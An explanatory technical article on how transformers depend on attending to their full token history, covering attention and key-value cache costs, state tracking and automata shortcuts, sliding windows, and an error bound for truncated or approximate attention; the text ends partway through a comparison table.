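# How much transformers depend on attending to their whole history, and what truncated or approximate attention costs

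## Attention, history and the Markov property

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, and most current large language models are transformers. These models predict text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or some other unit, such as the name of a square on a chessboard. For each prediction, a standard transformer uses an operation called attention, which gives it exact access to every earlier token. Attention takes more computation as the history grows, so engineers have a reason to limit it to a recent window or a few selected tokens, or to approximate it. How much this reduces performance has to be measured, and the results are hard to interpret because the same drop in a score can have quite different causes.

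### How attention reads the past

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. Each layer does most of its computation on each vector separately. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention is the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's. An earlier token can therefore affect a prediction only through attention.

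In each layer the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of earlier content is relevant to the current token, a key encodes what kind of content its own token has, and the value is the content itself. For the token at position $t$, attention compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including $t$, and returns a weighted average of the values:

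$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so every weight is positive and the weights add up to one. The condition $i\le t$ is the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

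Take a query of (2, 0, 2, 0) and three earlier tokens. The keys have four entries, so each dot product is divided by 2. (The current token's own key would normally take part as well; leaving it out shortens the sums.)

| Earlier token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
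| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (10, 10) |

The output is 0.844 × (10, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 10) + 0.042 × (10, 10), or about (8.9, 1.6), which is mostly the first token's content. Deleting the first token rescales the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, because softmax weights always sum to 1, and changes the output to (2.7, 10.0). Deleting the third token instead would change the output only slightly, to (8.8, 1.2).

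A real model runs many such computations in parallel. Each one is called a head and has its own matrices, and different heads can give the most weight to different tokens. The 2017 model had eight heads per attention layer. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, so no single list of weights shows which tokens matter.

A model has full attention when each token can draw directly and exactly on every earlier token, as in the formula above. Restricted attention means any truncated, windowed, sparse or approximate replacement.

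### What the access costs

In every head of every layer, a sequence of $n$ tokens requires $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons of a query with a key, so a hundred times more text means about ten thousand times more comparisons. The arithmetic in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to $n$, but at moderate lengths it is far larger than attention's. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, puts the ratio of attention's arithmetic to that of the other matrix multiplications at $n/8D$, where $D$ is the width of the model's vectors. For a width of 8,192, the two are equal at about 65,000 tokens. The chapter also describes FlashAttention, which computes attention in chunks to avoid holding the whole table of scores in memory. FlashAttention is still full attention, with the same output and quadratic arithmetic.

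A model reads a prompt in parallel but generates one token at a time, appending each to the sequence before predicting the next. Because of the causal mask, the keys and values of old tokens never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. According to *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025), the cache cuts the work for each new token from the order of $t^2$ to the order of $t$, but its memory use grows with every token.

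Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the cache size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per number, where the 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. Llama-3-70B has eight key-value heads, each shared by eight query heads, so its cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
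| Query-key comparisons, per head and layer | 500,500 | about 5 billion |
| Attention's arithmetic relative to the other matrix multiplications (width 8,192) | 1.5% | 153% |
| Key-value cache of Llama-3-70B | 0.33 GB | 33 GB |

Llama-3-70B stores 0.33 MB per token, so a single sequence of about 244,000 tokens would fill the 80 GB of an Nvidia H100 accelerator, before counting the model's weights. Memory grows linearly with the length of the text in all the models compared here, but the amount per token depends a good deal on their design. Llama-2-13B is a much smaller model but stores 0.82 MB per token, because its attention heads don't share keys and values. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector in place of full keys and values, and uses only 0.07 MB per token.

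The hardware has to store the cache and also read all of it again for every new token. Singh argues that at long lengths these reads, rather than arithmetic, limit the speed of generation. The usual remedy is to serve many users at once so that they share each read of the weights. They can't share cache reads in the same way, because every sequence has its own cache.

Vaswani and colleagues already considered restricting each token's attention to a neighbourhood of $r$ tokens. This reduces the computation in a layer from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $r\cdot n$, but information may then need about $n/r$ steps to get from one end of the sequence to the other, where full attention needs one. They left the idea for future work.

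### When the past stops mattering

Whether anything is lost by such an economy depends on how much the past has to contribute, and in one precise sense it often has nothing. A process has the Markov property if, once one knows its present state $S_t$, nothing about how it got there helps to predict what comes next:

$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t)=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)$$

Snakes and ladders has the Markov property because the next position depends only on the current positions of the counters and the next throw of the dice. Blackjack lacks it if the state is only the cards on the table, because a player who remembers which cards have gone knows more about the next one. Adding a tally of those cards to the state restores the property. McGill University's *Lecture 6* (2026), on sequential decision making, gives the general rule that anything one should have remembered counts as part of the state.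 Taken literally, the rule makes every process Markovian, since the complete history is itself a state. The question is then whether a much smaller state is enough.

For sequences of tokens, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give an exact criterion. Let $b_t$ be a summary computed from the tokens $X_1,\dots,X_t$. It is sufficient (they call it a belief state) if, for every bounded measurable function $f$ of the tokens still to come,

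$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T})\mid b_t]=\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T})\mid X_{1:t}]$$

A summary of the history is a Markovian state if it lets us predict anything about the rest of the sequence as well as the entire history would.

The word "every" matters because a summary can be good enough to predict the next token, for many tokens in a row, without being sufficient. Suppose a text contains a door code, then a page about the weather, then a question asking for the code. Halfway down the page, the code has no bearing on the next word, so a summary that omits it is good enough to predict that word. The same summary fails when the question comes a page later. A test that scores only ordinary next tokens can therefore make the early text look dispensable when it is not.

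### Hidden and visible states

The world that produced a sequence may have a compact Markovian state that is missing from the model's input. Most disagreements about how much transformers depend on their history stem largely from this gap.

Predicting chess moves from a list of earlier moves is a hidden-state task, meaning that it has a Markovian state but no single input token shows it. The squares of the pieces, whose turn it is, and the remaining rights to castle or capture en passant determine which moves are legal, and the order of the earlier moves adds nothing. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on games written as lists of moves, in a notation where "f1b5" gives the starting square and the destination but not the piece. Suppose White moves a rook from h1 to g1 on move 3 and leaves it there. By move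 40, the rook's position follows from the entry for move 3 and the absence of any later entry that moves or captures it. Each player's move takes two tokens, so the entry for move 3 is almost 150 tokens back, and no later token repeats it. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the last 50 tokens, their models predicted moves less well.

If the same game is given as a full record of the position at each step, instead of a list of moves, the latest step contains everything that determines which moves are legal, and a model could in principle ignore the rest. The game is then a visible-state task, meaning that each step of the input contains the Markovian state, or nearly so. Many robot-control problems are also visible-state tasks, because each step lists the positions and velocities of the joints. "Nearly" covers cases such as input that lists only positions, where the last two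 steps together give a rough velocity.

Whether a task is Markov depends on what the model has to predict. In a board game, a record of the position determines which moves are legal, but not which move a particular person will play, because the earlier moves are evidence of that person's strength and style. The same is true of predicting a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. If the probabilities are the same in every training sequence, the model can learn them once and then needs only the current state. But if each sequence has its own probabilities, the model has to estimate them from the jumps so far, and the running counts of those jumps become part of the state. An experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that the model was using history it didn't need.

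Nobody can write down the state for ordinary prose. A long-context test can show that a model does worse without the early chapters of a novel, but there is no reference summary to check whether the later chapters would have been enough.

### Two meanings of needing history

A model may need its history because the information is nowhere else. Without move 3 or anything computed from it, any predictor would have to guess about the rook. The model may also need its history because it doesn't use information that is available elsewhere. In a visible-state task, the latest step may contain all that matters, but a model trained with full attention also relies on earlier steps, so its predictions get worse when those steps are removed. Further training might completely repair this second kind of loss, but it can't repair the first unless the new model has a way to keep the information before the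 early tokens are gone.

In a task with a hidden state, early tokens can become redundant for a particular model even if later tokens never repeat their information. A blindfold chess player keeps a board in mind and updates it, rather than running through the whole list of moves before each reply. A transformer could in principle do something comparable by storing the position in the vectors of later tokens. Teoh and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives it no inherent incentive to do so, because it can use attention to look up past tokens when they become relevant and so doesn't have to compress the past at every step. The model needs the early moves as input, but whether it must still attend to them at move 40 depends on whether it has stored the position in later vectors.

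Which meaning matters depends on the decision at hand. Someone compressing a cache has a finished model and a memory budget. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes eviction methods as keeping at most a fixed number of key-value pairs, although any discarded pair might have contributed to every later step. The relevant test is to run the same model on the same work with and without this restriction. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the lost information was unavailable elsewhere or available but unused. Comparing the result with those of other studies is harder. Singh complains that studies report prediction quality on one body of text, retrieval accuracy on another and task scores on a third.

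That test is the wrong one for choosing an architecture, because part of the loss comes from running a model under conditions it wasn't trained for. A fair comparison uses two models trained the same way on the same data, one with full attention and one with restricted attention. Testing a claim about the cause, such as that transformers cannot track a game without attending to its earlier moves, requires a task whose true state the experimenter knows. The experimenter can then run the model with and without that state in the input and see whether supplying it removes the dependence on early tokens.

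## Why a transformer rereads its history instead of updating a state

A network that updated a state as it read could lose its old input without harm. Recurrent neural networks, an older kind of sequence model, work this way. A recurrent network keeps one vector, its hidden state, and revises it at every token:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,x_{t+1})$$

The new token is $x_{t+1}$, and $f$ is the same learned function at every step. The network never sees earlier tokens again, so it must store anything it will need later in the state when each token arrives. A transformer doesn't have to do this, and its architecture also makes it hard to update a state repeatedly in this way. The details of that architecture let a tester predict which deletions will hurt performance.

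### One layer per step

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the argument. Write $h_i^\ell$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, where $\ell=0$ is the vector that the token starts with. If we leave out the parts of a layer that work on each position separately, then

$$h_i^{\ell}=h_i^{\ell-1}+\mathrm{attn}_\ell\left(h_0^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

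Each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer below. Suppose position 0 starts with the initial state $s_0$. In layer 1, position 1 can read $s_0$ and combine it with its own token to get $s_1$. Position 2 needs $s_1$, but in layer 1 it can read only position 1's starting vector, which doesn't contain $s_1$ yet, so it can't compute $s_2$ until layer 2. Likewise, position 3 can't compute $s_3$ until layer 3, and position $t$ can't compute $s_t$ until layer $t$.

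Generating text one token at a time doesn't avoid this problem. By the time the model starts on token $t+1$, it has finished token $t$ in every layer, and $s_t$ may be in one of the upper ones. But each layer of token $t+1$ can read only what the layer beneath it produced for the earlier tokens, so $s_{t+1}$ ends up at least one layer above $s_t$. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the state as moving further up the stack with each input until the model runs out of layers. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so it could make at most 80 updates of this kind, on a text that may run to 100,000 tokens. Some newer designs add depth by running the same layers several times, but Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves up until it reaches the top.

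Grant and colleagues formalize the argument by proving that encoding $s_t$ at position $t$ takes at least $t$ layers. The theorem assumes that attention can produce a state only from the state just before it, which is false for many tasks. For example, to find out whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a model could flip a running answer at each 1, but it could also count all the 1s at once. The proof shows that a model with fewer layers than steps can't compute the state by updating it one step at a time, but such a model could still compute the same state in another way. Grant and colleagues call a solution anti-Markovian if it recomputes what it needs from the earlier tokens at each step instead of relying on a cumulative state.

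### Counting without a running count

Grant and colleagues used a task that requires tracking only a very simple state. Each sequence has between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token, and the model then has to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens and stop. It can do this by tracking whether the trigger has appeared and keeping a single count, which goes up by one for each demonstration token and down by one for each response token until it reaches zero. They trained two types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM, and transformers with two layers and one attention head. They analysed models that got more than 99% of sequences right.

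One experiment tested whether the transformers kept a running count by swapping vectors between sequences. In a two-layer model, a count that one token passes on to the next has to be in the first layer's output, because the second layer's attention is the last step that moves information between positions. The experiment therefore overwrote this output at one response token with the corresponding vector from a sequence with a different count. A model that relied on the vector for its count would continue as though it were in the other sequence, whereas a model that recounted at every step would finish the original sequence correctly.

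After the swap, the transformers still finished the original sequence correctly in 96.4% of trials. The score was 94.9% in a second version of the task, where random filler tokens prevented the models from reading the count off the positions. A high score means that the vector was not carrying the count, since swapping it made no difference in those trials.

Grant and colleagues searched the recurrent networks' hidden states for the part that encoded the count, then transplanted that part into another sequence. The LSTMs continued from the transplanted count in 99% of trials and the GRUs in 95%. When the same method was applied to the transformers, they did so in 11% to 13% of trials.

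The transformers instead computed something resembling a sum over the whole history. Each demonstration token contributes +1 and each response token contributes −1. Attention averages these contributions, and the average is zero exactly when there are equal numbers of demonstration and response tokens. In a one-layer model without position information, manually adding one token's contribution to the sum shifted the stopping point every time. The two-layer models in the basic version also relied partly on positions.

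Truncation should make a model that counts like this miscount by a predictable amount. If it is shown twelve demonstration tokens and the first five are deleted, it should stop after seven responses. The deletion would not affect an LSTM that had already read all twelve. These models are tiny, though, and with two layers they could not have run the serial loop to 20. The swaps show that they also did not use the available shortcut, in which the first layer computes a total at one token and the model reuses it at the next.

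### Composing the updates instead of applying them

A deeper model can also combine state updates in parallel, as *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows for finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current input. Each input therefore amounts to a function from states to states. Applying these functions in turn to the starting state takes as many steps as there are inputs. But the functions can also be combined before the state they will act on is known, and many of these combinations can be computed at the same time.

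Take three cups, A, B and C, standing in that order, and eight swaps of the cups in two places (L for left, M for middle, R for right). The serial method needs eight updates:

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | L, M | M, R | L, R | L, M | M, R | L, M | L, R | L, M |
| Order afterwards | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | ACB | CAB |

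The other method combines neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement. The rearrangement 231 puts the second cup first, the third cup second and the first cup third, turning ABC into BCA.

| Round | Combined rearrangements |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | swaps 1–2: 231; swaps 3–4: 231; swaps 5–6: 312; swaps 7–8: 231 |
| 2 | swaps 1–4: 312; swaps 5–8: 123 (no change) |
| 3 | swaps 1–8: 312 |

Applying 312 to ABC gives CAB, as before, but after three rounds instead of eight updates. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 17 rounds would be enough for 100,000 swaps. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length, and they prove that transformers of logarithmic depth and modest width can simulate any finite automaton. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) report in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the depth their theory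 requires closely matches the depth at which transformers can be trained successfully on such problems.

If the first two swaps are cut off, the remaining six still combine correctly to 231, but the model has to apply that to the order after swap 2, which it can no longer determine. If it assumes the original ABC, it answers BCA, with every cup in the wrong place. A better model wouldn't help much. If all three possible swaps are equally likely each time, the two missing swaps leave three equally likely orders, so no model can give the correct final order more than a third of the time. The serial method would have stored BCA after swap 2 and would need nothing else from the first two swaps.

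The damage is different if the model stops attending to the first two tokens but keeps the vectors it computed for the others while those two were visible. Li, Guo and Andreas's *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a version of the tree in which token 8 reads token 7 in the first layer, token 6 in the second and token 4 in the third. By then token 4's vector holds the combination of swaps 1–4, so the answer at swap 8 is still correct. At swap 9 the model would have to read token 1 itself, in a fourth layer, so it gets the answer wrong. Deleting early text and recomputing everything is therefore a harsher test than evicting old entries from a key-value cache.

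Some automata need even less depth. A single layer can determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s. It can give every token the same attention weight, which yields the share of 1s, and the rest of the layer can turn the count into odd or even. In a long string each token's weight is close to zero, but deleting a single 1 still flips the answer, so a small attention weight doesn't show that a token is dispensable.

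Liu and colleagues prove that for any "solvable" automaton, a constant depth is enough whatever the input length. These automata break down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that new values can overwrite. Tracking three cups falls into this class, and Li and colleagues show that one can find the final order by tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even, plus a count modulo 3. No transformer of constant depth and reasonable size can track five cups at every length, because that problem is not solvable in this sense, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, and theorists conjecture that they differ.

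### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs labeled with the state after each input. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs with enough layers exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, although individual runs were unstable.

Transformers that had learned to tell odd from even counts of 1s, using strings with about as many 0s as 1s, also did worse when that proportion changed, and their accuracy fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM stayed perfect in both cases. The transformers probably did worse because they count the 1s and had learned whether a count is odd or even only for counts that were common in training. Truncation also changes lengths and counts, so it can give such a model inputs unlike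 its training data as well as removing information.

Li and colleagues examined the mechanism more directly by fine-tuning small language models, mostly Pythia-160M, on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, again with a label after every step. They then changed the first rearrangement, which changes the final order, and restored the original vectors for the first $k$ tokens at one layer to see whether the original answer returned. If the model updated its state serially, the effect of the first rearrangement would move along by one token per layer. It moved much faster, and the run of early tokens that no longer mattered grew exponentially with each layer, as it would if the model used the tree.

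Some of Li and colleagues' models used the tree throughout. Others first computed whether the rearrangement was odd or even, then used something like the tree for the rest. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Li and colleagues found no sign of serial updating, nor of the pure constant-depth method for three objects. They caution that a model using an algorithm must show the matching pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses the algorithm. Both kinds of model worked up to about the training length and then failed abruptly.

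The label after every step matters. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, carried out more than 200,000 training runs to find the smallest training set from which a model could learn to add numbers modulo $m$. They compared a six-layer transformer with single-layer recurrent networks and tested on sequences of the same lengths as in training. The table gives their results for $m=2$, the odd-or-even task, when the training set mixes all lengths up to a maximum.

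| Model and labels | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Transformer, running answer at each token | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, running answer at each token | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The LSTM's tiny numbers slightly overstate its efficiency, because a training set size counted as sufficient if any one of 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed succeeded. The trend is still clear. Longer sequences contain more labelled steps, so they should reduce the number of examples needed. They do for the LSTM, but the number the transformer needs grows more than 400-fold.

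Ebrahimi and colleagues trace this to a failure to reuse what the model learns at one length when it meets another. They add up the examples that separate models need to learn each length on its own, and divide by the number that one model needs to learn all the lengths together:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}$$

A value well above 1 means that training at one length helps with the others. The recurrent networks reached such values in the formats that suited them. The transformers stayed near or below 1. Their $\kappa$ was 0.28 when they wrote out the running sums after the input, which was otherwise the format in which they learned best. In that format, one transformer for all lengths needed about three and a half times as many examples as all the single-length transformers combined. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to carry learning from one length to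 another, which the transformers lacked, an "induction bias", by analogy with the step from $n$ to $n+1$ in a mathematical proof.

### Overwriting and accumulating

The kind of update matters as much as the number of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels, illustrated by programs that set a variable once, overwrite it (x = 4), change it relative to its old value (x = x + 5), or copy or swap values between variables. If a program only overwrites x, a window that includes the most recent assignment is enough to determine its value. If the program keeps adding to x, a window that misses any addition since the last overwrite gives the wrong result. The cups are like the second case, because a swap never erases the effect of earlier swaps.

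The paper measures this difference as sensitivity, the number of steps at which a changed value could alter the final result. Samples from CruxEval, a set of Python functions for testing code understanding, cluster at very high and very low sensitivity. An average loss on code can therefore obscure the difference between programs that hardly need their early lines and those that need nearly all of them.

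The accompanying benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty and contains problems with up to 64,000 updates. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 updates, learned the two easier levels at those lengths but didn't generalise reliably to longer sequences. They never fully learned the hardest level, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, mastered all four levels at the training lengths and the first three at every length tested.

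This is consistent with the earlier successes with five objects, because those models received a label after every step, whereas StateBench trains on the sequence and its final state. Liu and colleagues had already found that a transformer could fail on five objects when they hid most of the intermediate labels, while an LSTM was unaffected.

Large commercial models have trouble with the same levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when values were only set or overwritten, but on the two harder levels they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Nobody could measure how much an attention window lowers the score on such a task at that length, because the score is already at chance.

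### Pretrained models wait for the question

Ordinary pretraining provides no labelled states, so a general-purpose language model may behave differently from Li and colleagues' models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied general-purpose models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what every box contains, gives instructions such as moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1, and ends with the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

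Tang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from a model's vectors, on the last token before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes could tell whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes for where each object was, regardless of the question, stayed below 30%, where guessing would give about 12%. If the model worked through the instructions in order, the box's earlier contents would show up in lower layers and its later contents in higher ones, but they did not. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it has the question.

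This kind of probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the result doesn't rule out an overall picture of the boxes. The task also makes gathering easy because every instruction names the object it affects, unlike the swaps in the cups example. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models don't compose updates, whereas those of Li and colleagues did.

If the model works out the contents of Box 1 only when it reaches the question, restricted attention must still let it attend to the sentences about Box 1 at that point. A method that discards tokens earlier must choose which ones to discard before it is clear which boxes the question will be about.

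### What later tokens can carry

A transformer's architecture allows it to summarize its history. The tree leaves combined updates in the vectors of later tokens, and a counting layer leaves a total. A large state also doesn't have to use up depth at every token. Mozer and colleagues note that a model can split the state into parts, such as the locations of two people in a story, and update each one independently. If a person moves twice in a hundred pages, their location then needs only two updates.

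There is direct evidence that some information outlives its source. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, gave five models a secret code followed by filler text and then a question asking for the code, with a choice of four answers. They kept only the latest 512 positions in the key-value cache, without recomputing the vectors that remained. At the first test point where the code's own entry was out of reach, the models chose correctly at these rates, where guessing would give 25%:

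| Model | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

The code had only just left the cache, so the tokens right after it were still there and could hold a copy. In a variant with a longer introduction to the code, DeLise and Cromelin moved the cutoff eight tokens further. Mistral and Muse Glimmer still scored 89% and 96%, but Llama dropped to 56% and both Qwen models were near chance. Mistral and Muse Glimmer are also the only two with sliding-window layers in their design, which suggests that training with restricted attention teaches a model to pass information on. But five models that differ in size and much else aren't enough to establish this. Retaining one code word for a few extra tokens is also much easier than keeping a state up to date.

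Even when the model has computed a state, it may be in too high a layer for lower layers to use when processing later text. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes a day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Suppose the model identifies this as a river bank only in its sixth layer. When it processes a later question about a cash machine at this bank, the first five layers can't use that conclusion and may link the machine to a financial bank. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake and answered that the man would probably find a cash machine there, though newer models are much less prone to it. Written reasoning avoids the problem by feeding the conclusion back in as text at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it. Some training objectives encourage the model to keep a compact state in its vectors without writing anything down.

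## Ways of restricting attention and how to estimate the error of each

Later tokens' vectors can hold copies of early information, but some restrictions destroy the copies along with the original. Restrictions also differ in whether they shrink the key-value cache or leave it at full size and read less of it at each step.

| Restriction | What the model computes | What it loses | What it saves |
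| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Full attention over the text that remains | Every trace of the deleted tokens | Computation and memory |
| Sliding window | Attention to the last w tokens in each layer | Direct access to older tokens | Computation and memory |
| Other fixed patterns | Attention to positions set in advance, such as the first few tokens plus a window | Direct access to tokens outside the pattern | Depends on the pattern |
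| Selection by score | Exact attention to the tokens or blocks that score highest for the current query | Tokens that the scoring misses, at this step only | Cache reads, but not cache size |
| Cache eviction | Exact attention to the keys and values still in the cache | The evicted entries, for good | Memory and cache reads |
| Hashing (Reformer) | Exact attention within groups of similar vectors | Matches that land in different groups | Comparisons |
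| Random features (Performer) | A random estimate of every weight | Accuracy, above all for high scores | Comparisons and memory |
| Linear attention | A lookup in a running sum of fixed size | Clean separation of the stored items | Comparisons and memory |

Truncation destroys the copies because the model recomputes every vector from the remaining text. DeLise and Cromelin measured the effect in the longer-introduction version of their secret-code test, when the last 512 tokens still included the code but not the introduction. The models picked the right code in 40% of trials when they recomputed everything from those 512 tokens, and in 96% when they kept the vectors they had computed earlier.

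### How far a stack of windows can reach

With a sliding window, copies survive and can travel. In one layer, the token at position $t$ attends to positions $t-w+1$ to $t$, so information moves forward by at most $w-1$ positions. The next layer reads vectors that already contain this information and can move it another $w-1$. If $R_\ell$ is the greatest distance that information can cover in $\ell$ layers, then

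$$R_0=0,\qquad R_\ell=R_{\ell-1}+(w-1),\qquad\text{so}\quad R_L=L(w-1)$$

With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, a prediction could depend on a token 131,040 positions back. DeLise and Cromelin, who derive the formula this way, stress that it describes possible dependence and doesn't guarantee that the model uses such distant tokens. Attention in each layer mixes the information with that of other tokens, and the model has to learn a chain of layers that keeps passing it on. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes that such chains are harder to learn.

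Each layer also adds its attention output to the vector it started from, and if the old vector dominates the sum, little information moves between tokens. For this reason, MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is about one window, regardless of depth. *LT2* (2026) considers layers whose output is 95% the old vector and 5% an even average over the window. Information from beyond one window needs at least two hops, and two hops leave 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of it. The paper puts the practical horizon at about 1.5 windows for any number of layers.

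That calculation follows only one route, but in a 32-layer model any of 496 pairs of layers could make the two hops. If we add up all the routes under the same assumptions, about a sixth of the influence on a token comes from more than 1.5 windows back, and this share grows with depth. The average distance is still only 0.8 windows, out of a possible 32, so the formula $L(w-1)$ greatly overstates the typical distance.

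DeLise and Cromelin's longest test supports the same conclusion. Each text began with a statement that the code would follow a certain marker, followed by filler, the marker with the code, more filler and the question. By the time of the question, the code was 32 to 256 positions outside the same 512-position cache. When the statement came less than a window before the code, Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 95% of trials and Mistral in 54%. With a longer gap the figures were 63% and 40%, and the other three models were close to chance. Mistral has 32 layers, so with this window it could in principle reach back 16,352 positions.

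Many designs mix window layers with full-attention layers. *InfiX-V1* (2026) is a language model with one full-attention layer for every three window layers, and each window layer receives vectors that already draw on the whole text. Replacing full layers with window layers at this ratio still lowered performance, but giving the window layers more key-value heads recovered most of the loss. In this model, the window layers were therefore limited by their capacity rather than their reach.

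A fixed pattern can also follow the structure of the input. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the document that answers a question. Each document attends only to itself, and the question attends to all of them. Because the documents are independent, blocking attention between them loses little.

### The dropped-mass bound

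Suppose restricted attention keeps some tokens and drops the rest. Let $d$ be the dropped mass, the share of full attention's weights on the dropped tokens. Let $\bar v_K$ be the weighted average of the kept values and $\bar v_D$ that of the dropped ones. Full attention returns a mixture of the two:

$$o_{\text{full}}=(1-d)\,\bar v_K+d\,\bar v_D$$

Restricted attention recomputes the softmax over the kept tokens, so that their weights again add up to one, and returns $\bar v_K$. Subtracting gives

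$$o_{\text{restricted}}-o_{\text{full}}=d\,(\bar v_K-\bar v_D)$$

If every value vector has length at most $V$, so does each average. The two averages are therefore at most $2V$ apart, and the error is at most $2dV$.

Li and Lee (2026) derive the same equality in *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention*. They call the retained share $1-d$ "coverage", while Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call it "attention sparsity" in *SSA*, so higher sparsity in that paper means a smaller loss. Shen, Lu and colleagues also replace $2V$ in the bound with the length of the longest dropped value plus the length of the restricted output, which never loosens the bound.

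These results all apply to one head at one step, and assume that full and restricted attention use the same queries, keys and values and that the remaining weights are rescaled. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) shows that if the kept tokens retain their original weights instead, the error is $d\,\bar v_D$. Rescaling gives a smaller error when the kept and dropped values are similar on average, and a larger error when the dropped values are close to zero.

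Suppose one relevant key has a score of 8 and 999 others each have a score of 0. Since $e^8\approx 2{,}981$ and $e^0=1$, the relevant key has a weight of 2,981/3,980, or about 75%. The table compares two restrictions in this case and again with 100,000 keys.

| | 1,000 keys | 100,000 keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant key's weight under full attention | 74.9% | 2.9% |
| **Keep the relevant key and 50 others** | | |
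| Dropped mass | 23.8% | 97.1% |
| Bound on the error | 0.48V | 1.94V |
| Relevant key's weight afterwards | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| **Drop only the relevant key** | | |
| Dropped mass | 74.9% | 2.9% |
| Bound on the error | 1.50V | 0.06V |

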